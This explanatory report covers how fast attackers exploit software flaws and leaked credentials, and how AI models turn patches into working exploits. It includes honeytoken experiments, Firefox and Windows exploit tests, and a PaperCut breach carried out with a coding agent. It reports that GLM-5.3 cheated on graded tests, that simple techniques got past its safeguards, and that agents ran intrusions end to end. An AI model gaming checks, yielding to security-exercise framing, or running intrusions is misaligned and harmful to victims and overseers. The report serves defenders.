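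Better detection can make attacks look faster than before. Suppose attackers first use one flaw three days after its disclosure in 2019, and another three days after its disclosure in 2025. The first attack is discovered 400 days after disclosure, when a victim calls in investigators, while a decoy server records the second on the day it happens. The measured delay falls from 400 days to 3, even though the attackers were no faster. Decoys also miss attacks, because they record only attempts against themselves, and only after somebody switches them on.

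Attackers can also seem to slow down when they have only become harder to spot, because their attacks are listed later. An analyst who sees only the dates cannot tell a change in detection from a change in speed. One way around this is to measure every flaw with the same instrument, as McDaniel and colleagues did with DScope, a network of cloud machines that records the unsolicited traffic it receives. They used two years of this traffic to date the attacks on 63 threats. The sample is small, and such a network will miss an attack aimed at a few chosen victims.

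### Better ways to measure

The simplest way to deal with censoring is to follow every flaw for the same length of time and ignore whatever happens later. Householder and colleagues did this when they reported that 4.1% of flaws had public exploit code within 365 days. Flaws from 2016 and 2019 had equal time to count towards that figure. The drawback is that the figure for flaws from December 2026 can't be calculated until the end of 2027. A shorter period, such as the 90 days that Lbath and colleagues used, gives an earlier answer but misses slower attacks.

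Survival curves make use of the recent flaws as well. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, works out the share of flaws still unattacked after each day on which an attack occurs. If *n* flaws are unattacked and under observation just before that day, and attackers hit *d* of them, the share is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, for every attack day up to t

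A flaw counts in *n* for as long as it has been observed, then drops out without being counted as attacked or safe. For example, 200 flaws might follow the invented timetable, with 100 disclosed 180 days ago and 100 disclosed 30 days ago.

1. By day 0 attackers have hit 50 of the 200, so the unattacked share is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.
2. In days 1 to 30 they hit 30 of the remaining 150, which gives 0.75 × (1 − 30/150) = 0.60.
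3. The 60 recent flaws still unattacked now drop out, because nobody has watched them any longer. Of the 60 older ones that remain, attackers hit 20 by day 180, which gives 0.60 × (1 − 20/60) = 0.40.

The share passes 50% between days 31 and 180, so the true median lies in that range, but the median of the 100 attacks seen so far would be day 0 or very soon after.

This method has a long record in medicine, and researchers already apply it to software flaws. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses it to study how long Linux flaws take to get fixed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, prefers the method's median to a mean because extreme cases affect it less. The method needs one adjustment for attacks, because the example assumed that attackers would eventually use all 200 flaws. They actually use about one in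 a hundred or fewer, and nobody knows in advance which. A curve for all disclosed flaws would never fall to 50%, so it would have no median.

An analyst can report the share of disclosed flaws attacked by a given day. If the 100 flaws in the earlier example came from 10,000 disclosed that year, attackers would have exploited 0.25% of the 10,000 by day 0, 0.40% by day 30 and 0.60% by day 180. These shares mean the same thing every year, but they would fall if the number of CVE records grew faster than the number of attacks, so the counts should appear next to them. Delays in reporting attacks would still make the newest flaws look safer than they are.

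Attack times for zero-days and n-days should be reported separately, because quick patching can prevent attacks only on n-days and a single mean doesn't show the proportion of each. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately, with a third group for cases where both events fall on the same day in an unknown order.

The last remedy is for the catalogues' publishers to give the date of the first known attack separately from the date of listing, as Jericho, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy all want. CISA must know the attack date for at least some of its entries, and Jericho sees no security reason to withhold it, since it would help defenders and tell attackers nothing useful. Such dates would still depend on what investigators had detected, but they would remove the largest source of error in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, where nearly two thirds of the exploitation dates are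 the day somebody updated a list.

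## How soon leaked passwords and keys are used

Exposure and first use are easier to date for leaked credentials than for software flaws, because a researcher can leak a credential on purpose. The researcher creates a fake password or key that no honest person has a reason to use, called a honeytoken or canary token, then publishes it at a known time and logs every attempt to use it. In these experiments, when a key is posted on the sites that thieves watch most closely, someone usually tries it within minutes. This was already true before AI agents were in practical use, so AI had little of this interval left to shorten.

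### How thieves collect credentials

Most of the experiments use AWS keys, which give access to accounts at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Someone with a key may be able to read the owner's stored data or rent servers at the owner's expense. Developers often paste keys into code for convenience, and some of that code ends up in public repositories on GitHub, which are project folders that anyone can read.

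Harvesting programs watch for new public code, pick out strings that match known formats and try them. *Argus* (2025), a paper on detecting leaked secrets, notes that AWS key identifiers, for example, may begin with "AKIA". The programs usually test a key with GetCallerIdentity, a harmless request that confirms the key works by returning the account it belongs to. Thieves, researchers and security firms all use this request, so a log entry alone does not show who sent it.

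Other programs visit one web server after another and request the files where developers tend to keep secrets. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes one that visited a set of decoy servers in late August and early September 2026. It requested general settings files and the files where AI coding tools store their keys, using the forged names of web crawlers belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. The forged names are not evidence that the thief used AI.

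Malware takes credentials straight from the owner's machine. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, criminals hid malicious code in packages on npm, the public store of JavaScript components, and the code searched each machine that installed one for credentials. GitGuardian, a firm that scans code for leaked secrets, found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines in the stolen data, and at least 3,760 still worked when it checked them (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Most of the machines were automated build servers. Such compromises were rare in 2023, but in 2026 new ones were found every week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments* (2026).

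Stolen passwords circulate on criminal forums, in lists for sale and on paste sites, where people post plain text for anyone to read. At a 2017 workshop of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Robert Hoback of the US Secret Service described "account checkers", programs that try lists of stolen email addresses and passwords on company websites. Criminals were selling versions for about 85 well-known businesses. The method works because many people reuse passwords. *How long does it take to get owned?* (Wardle, 2019) cites two studies that put the share of users who do so at 38% and 67%.

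### Timing the first use

At the same workshop, the FTC's staff presented their own test. They invented about 100 consumers, each with a name, address, phone number, email address, password and means of payment, and posted the details on a paste site twice, a week apart. The first attempt to use the details came an hour and a half after the first posting and nine minutes after the second. The staff logged one attempt in the week before the first posting, 119 in the week after it and 1,108 in the week after the second. Within two weeks, thieves had tried to charge $12,825 to the invented consumers.

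The staff posted the same data both times, so the difference in speed came from how and when they posted it. A Twitter bot that looks for new leaks picked up the second posting, which drew about 550 views, compared with about 100 for the first. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrooks tried to steal these identities in just nine minutes*, most of the passwords were wrong, and two-factor authentication protected the email accounts with working passwords by also requiring a code sent to the owner's phone.

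Wardle, then a master's student at Royal Holloway, published logins for eleven invented people on paste sites in the summer of 2018. Over six weeks, five intruders used them. The first logged in 34 minutes after the leak, the second after an hour, the third after about 100 hours, and the last two after nearly four weeks. All five used passwords posted in plain text. Four other postings contained only hashes, scrambled versions of passwords that a thief has to crack, and nobody logged in with those. One of the four had drawn far more views than the rest of the early postings, so a large audience did not guarantee a quick attack.

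Attackers use keys leaked on GitHub sooner. For Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, researchers published working AWS keys in public repositories. Within a minute, somebody was using the first key to list the account's servers, users and permissions. The researchers then leaked a key with more privileges, and within a minute the account received more than 1,000 requests to start servers of the largest size available. Amazon suspended the account automatically.

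Two experiments compared how soon AWS keys were used after being leaked in different places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports one by Cybenari, a security consultancy, and Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* describes the other. The table gives the shortest time before a key was used in each place, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Where the key was | Cybenari (ThreatDown) | Orca Security |
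|---|---|---|
| npm | under 60 seconds | – |
| PyPI, the Python package store | 119 seconds | – |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Pastebin, a paste site | 50 minutes | – |
| Amazon S3 storage | – | 8 hours |
| Web server | 47 hours | no use |
| DockerHub, a store of packaged software | 6.9 days | no use |
| Amazon's own store of packaged software | – | 4 months |

Thieves seem to scan the busiest code sites constantly and look elsewhere only occasionally. Nobody tried the tokens Cybenari left on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, according to *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, prog.world's translation of the study. Finding a key also doesn't always lead to using it. Visitors reached Orca's decoy web server within three minutes, but none tried the key on it.

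Each of these figures is the fastest time for one place, so it depends on luck and on how many tokens the researchers left there. *Publishing Fake AWS API Keys on My Site* (nelson.cloud) reports a first alert about two minutes after fake keys went up on a personal website, compared with 47 hours on Cybenari's web server. Accounts of a single test can also differ. The translation puts the first attempt on the GitHub token within a few seconds, not at 127 seconds.

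A larger experiment, Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (June 2026), gives a better idea of the typical delay. Codatus put one live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made each repository public for one of five periods ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first outside use came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. No outsider reached any of the repositories that were public for 60 seconds.

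Thieves took six minutes in Codatus's 2026 test and two in Orca's 2023 test, but the tests differ too much in design to show whether thieves are getting faster or slower. Codatus switched whole repositories from private to public, and peternovakdev, who posted the results in an online forum, agreed with a commenter that something must delay when such repositories appear.

### Checks, abuse and friendly scanners

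Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and 134 of those uses only checked that a key worked. Two internet addresses at the hosting company OVH made 126 of those checks and kept re-checking the keys for a day. The other eight came from a machine running TruffleHog, a free program that finds secrets and tests them. Only one visitor did more, listing the servers and databases in the accounts behind two of the keys.

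As with WannaCry, the time to exploitation depends on which uses count as hostile. If any outside check counts, the fastest time is six minutes. If somebody must also explore the account, 73 of the 75 keys had no hostile use, so there is no median time.

Some of the quickest checks come from defenders. A researcher interviewed for The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2024) leaked AWS keys on GitHub and saw Amazon test them almost before the page could refresh. GitGuardian then tested them several times in the first few minutes. An experiment that counts every use as an attack may therefore measure how fast defenders act instead of attackers. Codatus left Amazon's own actions out of the 139 and could not connect any of the remaining uses to GitGuardian, which had emailed warnings about nine of the repositories.

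Criminals try some leaked keys by hand. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes tests in which scripts made many of the requests, the fastest coming less than ten minutes after the leak. A smaller number of requests appeared to come from an ordinary web browser, which suggests that a person was trying the key.

Recent reports of use within seconds measure from the theft of a credential, while Codatus's eight minutes also include the time the thieves took to find the key. Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, hrbrmstr's decoy servers handed out about 52 sets of fake AWS credentials to visitors. Twice, the thief's program tried stolen credentials ten seconds after taking them, on the cheapest AI model that Amazon rents out. An article on longform.social describes six cases from May 2026 in which 30 to 105 seconds passed between the theft of a credential and its first successful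 check.

The purpose of the ten-second tests is uncertain because Amazon refused every request to use the model. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief may have been checking the credentials before selling them, looking for free use of AI models, or finding out what else the credentials could access.

### How defenders respond

The easiest defence is to stop a key from becoming public. GitHub's Push Protection blocks an upload when it recognises a secret in the code, and GitGuardian thinks this is one reason why the number of secrets per repository has hardly changed in recent years. The total is still growing. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, while the number of commits (batches of changes that developers upload) rose by about 43%. Push Protection recognises only the kinds of key it has patterns for, and new services appear faster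 than their patterns are added. GitGuardian gives the example of 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

Passwords, keys and other secrets were leaking on GitHub before AI coding tools existed. Meli, McNiece and Reaves monitored the site for six months for *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), the first large study of secrets on GitHub. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) recounts that new secrets kept leaking throughout that period.

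Once a key is public, GitHub's secret scanning can report it to the company that issued it. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond by disabling the key, warning its owner or both. Amazon usually attaches a "quarantine" policy that removes the key's most dangerous permissions but leaves it working. In Codatus's test, GitHub reported each key at once, but the harvesters began checking keys six minutes after exposure and the quarantine took effect only after 4.5 to 9 hours.

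Amazon says that quarantining a leaked key reduces the risk without immediately disrupting the customer's systems, and that customers are responsible for replacing their own keys, Techzine reports. The restrictions still permit some damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*.

Hiding a leaked key does not stop others from using it. Of the 139 outside uses that Codatus logged, 38 came after the repository was private again. GitGuardian found working credentials on servers that owners had accidentally left open to the web, and in several cases they still worked after the owners closed the servers. The unprotected period ends only when the key is revoked, and many owners never do this. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. If owners keep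 revoking them at that rate, the number still working will halve in about eight years.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports an even higher share for AWS keys. On 10 August 2026, the company, which makes TruffleHog, retested 10,616 keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. Amazon had quarantined 929 of the working keys, at least 112 of them three or more years earlier. These figures do not show whether owners generally ignore the warning, because they do not include the number of quarantined keys that owners had revoked.

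Some keys that work for years pose little danger. The median working key was about five years old, and in the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could read, median spending in July 2026 was three cents. Most of those keys give access to abandoned experiments, which is partly why nobody replaces them. But 768 gave full control of a company's AWS account.

Owners of live systems may instead wait because, as GitGuardian explains, the same key may be in several repositories, build systems and copies of the software, and replacing it can break something that works. Others don't know about the leak. Demir and colleagues loaded about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, exposed for 12 months on average. Most of the keys were in JavaScript files that tools generate when developers publish a site, so a scan of the original code would have missed many of them. The researchers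 emailed the affected organisations, and within two weeks about half of the keys were gone.

Honeytokens are fake credentials that set off an alarm when used, so a thief who tests stolen keys quickly is detected sooner. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intruder who copied a batch of the software company's stored secrets and ran TruffleHog to see which ones worked. One was a fake AWS key, and testing it set off an alarm. A thief who tests every key within ten seconds will trigger such an alarm in that time, but somebody still has to revoke the real keys in the batch.

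### What AI could change

Thieves would gain little by checking leaked keys sooner. In Codatus's test, most first visits came after about eight minutes, and Amazon restricted no key before 4.5 hours. A thief who arrived after ten seconds would extend a lead of more than four hours by less than eight minutes, or about 3%. The extra time would matter only if the developer fixed the mistake almost at once, for example by making the repository private again after 60 seconds and revoking the key. Thieves could catch that case without AI by monitoring GitHub more closely.

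AI has had a more visible effect on the number and kind of keys that leak. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December, and Claude Code commits were only 0.4% of the total, so they account for little of the year's growth in leaked secrets. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% to about 1.28 million. Because running AI models costs money, these keys give thieves a new reason to harvest secrets, even if the thieves use no AI themselves.

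AI could also help thieves sort leaked material, judge what each key is worth and exploit the accounts.

Sorting real keys from false ones is already easy when the service that issued a key will confirm whether it works. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million strings that looked like keys and reduced them to the 1,748 real ones with ordinary automatic checks, without a language model. But GitGuardian counts 1.3 million leaked secrets that nobody can check this way, such as passwords to a company's internal systems. It rates 17,000 of them as critical and another 80,000 as high risk. To find those, a thief has to work out from the surrounding text what each password opens, and language models are good at reading such text. *Argus* uses several cooperating AI agents to decide from context whether a developer exposed a secret by accident, and *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software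 Repositories via LLMs* applies language models to a similar task. Both are meant for defenders. Thieves could build similar tools, but there is no sign in the honeytoken experiments that they have.

In Wardle's experiment, nobody used the hashed passwords, although Wardle found that a suitable cracking program could recover those in one posting in less than five minutes. The intruders evidently took the logins that needed no effort. If an AI agent could crack the rest with almost no effort, messy leaks that now go unused could be exploited within minutes.

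Judging a key's value is also partly automatic. On 3 September 2026, hrbrmstr saw a second group use stolen credentials to check how much email each account was allowed to send. The group made 34 requests in one second, which a script can do. Truffle Security also sorted its keys with simple queries about permissions and spending, and it has since released a program that investigates a key's permissions. A language model would help more where the value lies in documents or private messages. Few keys are worth much, so better sorting could direct thieves to the 768 that control company accounts.

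The exploitation of accounts has the most room to speed up. Only one of the visitors in Codatus's test looked beyond the key itself. The 768 powerful keys still worked in August 2026 although anyone could find them, which suggests that thieves have more keys than they have time to exploit, though criminals may have been using some of those accounts without their owners noticing. A backlog of unused keys would fit Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled attackers has held back attacks. Scripts can already do simple damage, as the 1,000 requests to start servers showed, but a person has to explore an unfamiliar company's systems, find further credentials and work out what to steal. An AI agent could do this for many accounts at once.

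Honeytokens can't be used to time this step because most of them don't give access to anything. Researchers can instead let AI agents attack deliberately vulnerable cloud accounts, and Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (2026) describes two such tests. In a real attack in July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached several credentials that the company's services used. The system ran the intrusion from beginning to end, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

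## How fast AI can turn a patch into a working exploit

Anyone who finds a leaked key can use it at once, but someone who learns of a software flaw must first build an exploit. That used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to install the patch. In tests, AI models now do it within hours, for one or two thousand dollars. The public record of exploit code shows no such speed-up, though it might well not show one even if attackers were already using AI this way.

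### Why a patch gives away the flaw

A security patch changes the part of a program that contains the mistake. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed and often work out what was wrong. For open-source software, this means reading two versions of the source code. Microsoft publishes Windows only as compiled code, which is hard to read, so the comparison takes special tools and more patience.

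Once attackers know the mistake a patch fixes, they still have to find an input that triggers it, and that input usually just crashes the program. To take control of the machine, they have to turn the crash into a way of reading and changing memory, then get past the browser's and operating system's defences against such attacks. Few people could do all of this reliably, and Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, take exploit prices as a sign of that scarcity. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome ones. Those prices were for exclusive attacks on unpatched flaws, so an exploit for a patched flaw was presumably worth far less.

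A 2017 RAND Corporation study of privately held zero-day exploits, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, found that the median time to build a working exploit after discovering a flaw was 22 days. Attacks on patched flaws, known as n-days, often took longer to appear. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. That time may not all have been spent building exploits, since nobody knows when the attackers started work.

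### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave six Claude models 18 recent fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. For each fix, a model received the changed code, the severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the change. It had no internet access and no description of the flaw.

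The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the fixed one, which shows that the model has found the flaw that the patch fixed. The second was to write a full exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript code cannot normally reach, again only in the old version. Each model had three attempts at each task. Xiao and colleagues then ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. These exploits had to start from an ordinary user's account and gain full control of the machine.

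| Result | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all the crashes | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Full exploits by Opus 4.8, a public model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. It built a full exploit for one rated unlikely, so administrators who patch in the order of those ratings may be leaving exploitable flaws until last.

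The Firefox result matters most for the window because Mozilla develops the browser in public. The fixes were visible in the source code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them, and users had no update to install during that time. An attacker who needed RAND's 22 days, and started when the fix appeared, would finish three days after the release, when many copies of Firefox would already have updated themselves. An attacker who needed 12 hours would have an exploit more than 18 days before the release. The comparison is rough, since RAND's figure counts from the discovery of a flaw and covers other products, but it shows how a gap that used to be fairly safe can become the main danger.

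### An open-weight model against Firefox

Few people could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download and run GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had it try to attack the whole browser. The goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could steal saved passwords or login cookies this way.

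According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 was given the current Firefox version, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. It was instructed to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then worked without help. Mozilla publicly describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 identified them anyway and chose which flaws to exploit.

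The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The result of six out of six is slightly less impressive than it looks. The six versions were three major releases and one small update to each, so they shared most of their code. The fixes alone also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions. Each of those attacks needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's remaining protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so an attacker repeating the method would have to find another. The team had also spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 per version, though an attacker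 could probably avoid much of that cost.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome is safe, since a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Anthropic compared the two models on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, as Lbath and colleagues report. If both models made about 410 attempts, chance would often produce a two-point gap, so the test doesn't show that either is better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) stress that its safeguards are weak. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this point because it sells models with stricter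 safeguards, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they presented the task as a security exercise.

An attacker with a 12% success rate can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). But real flaws vary in difficulty. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at triggering each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it succeeded every time on seven of them. Repeated attempts therefore add nothing on the easy flaws and may never work on the hardest. An attacker with a month's patches to choose from can still target the easy ones.

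### When a rumour is enough

In these tests the model could read the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that an attacker may need much less. Maintainers had shared a security patch for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. By Madhavapeddy's account, quoted in Willison (2026), his website was receiving probes for a flaw of that type about ten minutes after the patch appeared. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) also reproduces his finding that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough description alone, which would have allowed an attack long before the fix was released.

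This is one maintainer's experience, and it doesn't give a success rate. Madhavapeddy knew the code well and knew there was something to find, unlike an outsider with a vague rumour. Scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so the ten minutes may be partly coincidence. But GLM-5.3's ability to spot disguised fixes in Firefox supports the same conclusion.

If Madhavapeddy is right, more has to be kept secret than before. People who find a software flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details. The arrangement assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. RAND's study put the chance of that at about 5.7% a year for privately held zero-days, or roughly 1.4% over 90 days. If an agent needs only a hint to find a flaw, that figure is far too low for any flaw that people are discussing, and volunteers who work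 in public can hardly prepare a fix without discussing it.

There are signs that the assumption is already failing. Lbath and colleagues note that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites are written in, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date.

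Ament and colleagues advise developers to ship fixes faster and keep them private until then. They also suggest not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Madhavapeddy's proposals, as summarised by a reader of Schneier's blog, include private development, continuous releases and blocking attacks at the network until users have updated. If a rumour of a flaw is enough for an attacker to work from, faster release is probably more reliable than secrecy, because it helps even when the secret gets out.

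### What the tests leave out

Researchers choose targets on which they can check success automatically. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program to make the results easier to verify, so the exploits would still have had to get past the full browser's protections. The Windows flaws they chose raise an existing user's privileges, so an attacker would first need some other way onto the machine. Other kinds of software may be easier or harder to exploit.

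The times also make the models look better than they are. For each Firefox flaw, Xiao and colleagues plotted the fastest successful attempt out of three, and they left out the flaws on which every attempt failed. The "12 hours" therefore describes only eight of the 18 flaws, and someone who ran one attempt at a time would usually wait longer. An attacker who needed to exploit one particular flaw, say because the intended victim ran only one vulnerable program, would fail more often than succeed.

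Attackers also need more than a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues say that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources. Their Windows exploits only had to work on one build of the system, whereas real networks contain many versions and configurations, and an exploit that fails may crash the machine and alert its owner. Someone with a browser exploit has to get victims to visit a web page. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers who find these steps difficult have easier routes, such as stolen passwords, so making exploits easier to produce need not lead to a proportionate rise in break-ins.

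Some of the omissions make the tests understate what attackers could do with AI. Xiao and colleagues limited each attempt to three million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but an attacker with more money could use more. Models have also improved since Xiao and colleagues reported their results in June 2026.

Cheating can also inflate a model's score if the grader checks only the final answer. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 sometimes cheated to get correct answers in its tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The Anthropic tests guarded against this by changing the secret at random and running each Firefox exploit against the fixed version too.

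### What public exploit code can show

In Lbath and colleagues' data, public exploit code took a median of 5 days to appear in 2026, up from 1 to 2. This slowdown may not contradict these tests, because the 2026 figure covers only flaws published by about July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

Even without that cut-off, the median would be a weak test of how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. Researchers who discover a flaw often write code to demonstrate it, without using the patch, and publish that code when the flaw becomes public or soon after. The median is already just one or two days, so it can hardly fall much further.

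AI could even raise the median time from a flaw's disclosure to public exploit code. Suppose people publish code for five flaws after 0, 1, 1, 4 and 30 days, a median of 1. AI tools then make it easy to write code for four less interesting flaws that people would otherwise have ignored, and that code appears after 5, 7, 9 and 12 days. The median of all nine is 5, although no exploit for the original five came later. There is no direct evidence that this happened in 2026, but the amount of public code has certainly grown. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025, and the coverage of flaws in the year of their disclosure rose by 16.5%, according to *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (Bettini, 2026). Much of the growth was AI-written code, some of which did not work or was misleading.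 A broken exploit published on the day of disclosure would lower the median, so the median can be wrong in either direction.

The larger problem is that attackers have little reason to publish their exploits, which lose their value once others can copy them and defenders can study them. Bettini reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, though the gangs evidently had working code for all of them. So even if public exploits are appearing no faster than before, or more slowly, attackers may be building private ones much faster. It is just as possible that attackers haven't started using AI this way on any scale.

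### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Whether ordinary criminals can do what Mythos Preview did depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. A company can restrict or monitor a closed model, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. The main measurements of the lag come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their results differ somewhat.

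| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Best scores on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |

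A couple of months either way matters a good deal here. Barry's index implies that GLM-5.3 should be about level with the newest closed models from six or seven months before its release. Those were about as capable as Opus 4.6, which built one Firefox exploit in Xiao and colleagues' test, while Mythos Preview built eight. GLM-5.3 should therefore be well short of Mythos Preview, which was only four months older, but the two were level in Anthropic's browser benchmark. The index averages many skills, and GLM-5.3 may be unusually strong at building exploits, as the attacks on Firefox suggest.

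Benchmarks can also make models look closer in ability than they are. Epoch AI found that scores on several tests used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Newer, harder tests revealed the difference.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. A typical Firefox fix in Anthropic's test took longer than that, 19 days, to reach users. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months, during which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. To benefit, users need the resulting fixes on their machines before someone with a downloaded model uses those fixes to work out an exploit.

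## Attacks in which AI is known to have been used

The laboratory tests show that AI can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Showing that AI has sped up real attacks is harder, because a victim usually sees only the attacker's traffic, and an exploit written by a model can look much like one written by a person. The best evidence comes from attackers who left their working files where investigators could read them. AI did much of the work in those cases, but it is far less clear that this made the first attack come sooner.

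### PaperCut

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 it published a notice about two flaws that together let anyone on the internet run commands on a PaperCut server. GreyNoise, a firm whose sensors record attacks across the internet, had been tracking one attacker's server since early July and reconstructed what the attacker did next. All times are in UTC.

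| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its notice |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the notice and copies of the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The attacker's tools compare the two versions and build exploits |
| 16:35 | The attacker sets up a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
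| 21:00 | Control of every Windows account on that target's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker broke into at least 440 servers. GreyNoise traced them to 395 organisations, many of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes. In many other cases the attacker broke in and then did nothing for days.

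Investigators could tell that AI was involved because the attacker had left a folder of working files open to the web. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber found the folder while investigating a break-in, and its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes notes written from an assistant's point of view. One recorded that the assistant was preparing material "requested by user", and another that the user had interrupted a long scan. Each note listed what was finished, what had failed and what to try next, so that a later session could carry on. GreyNoise identified the software as Codex, OpenAI's tool for running coding agents, which the attacker had connected to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

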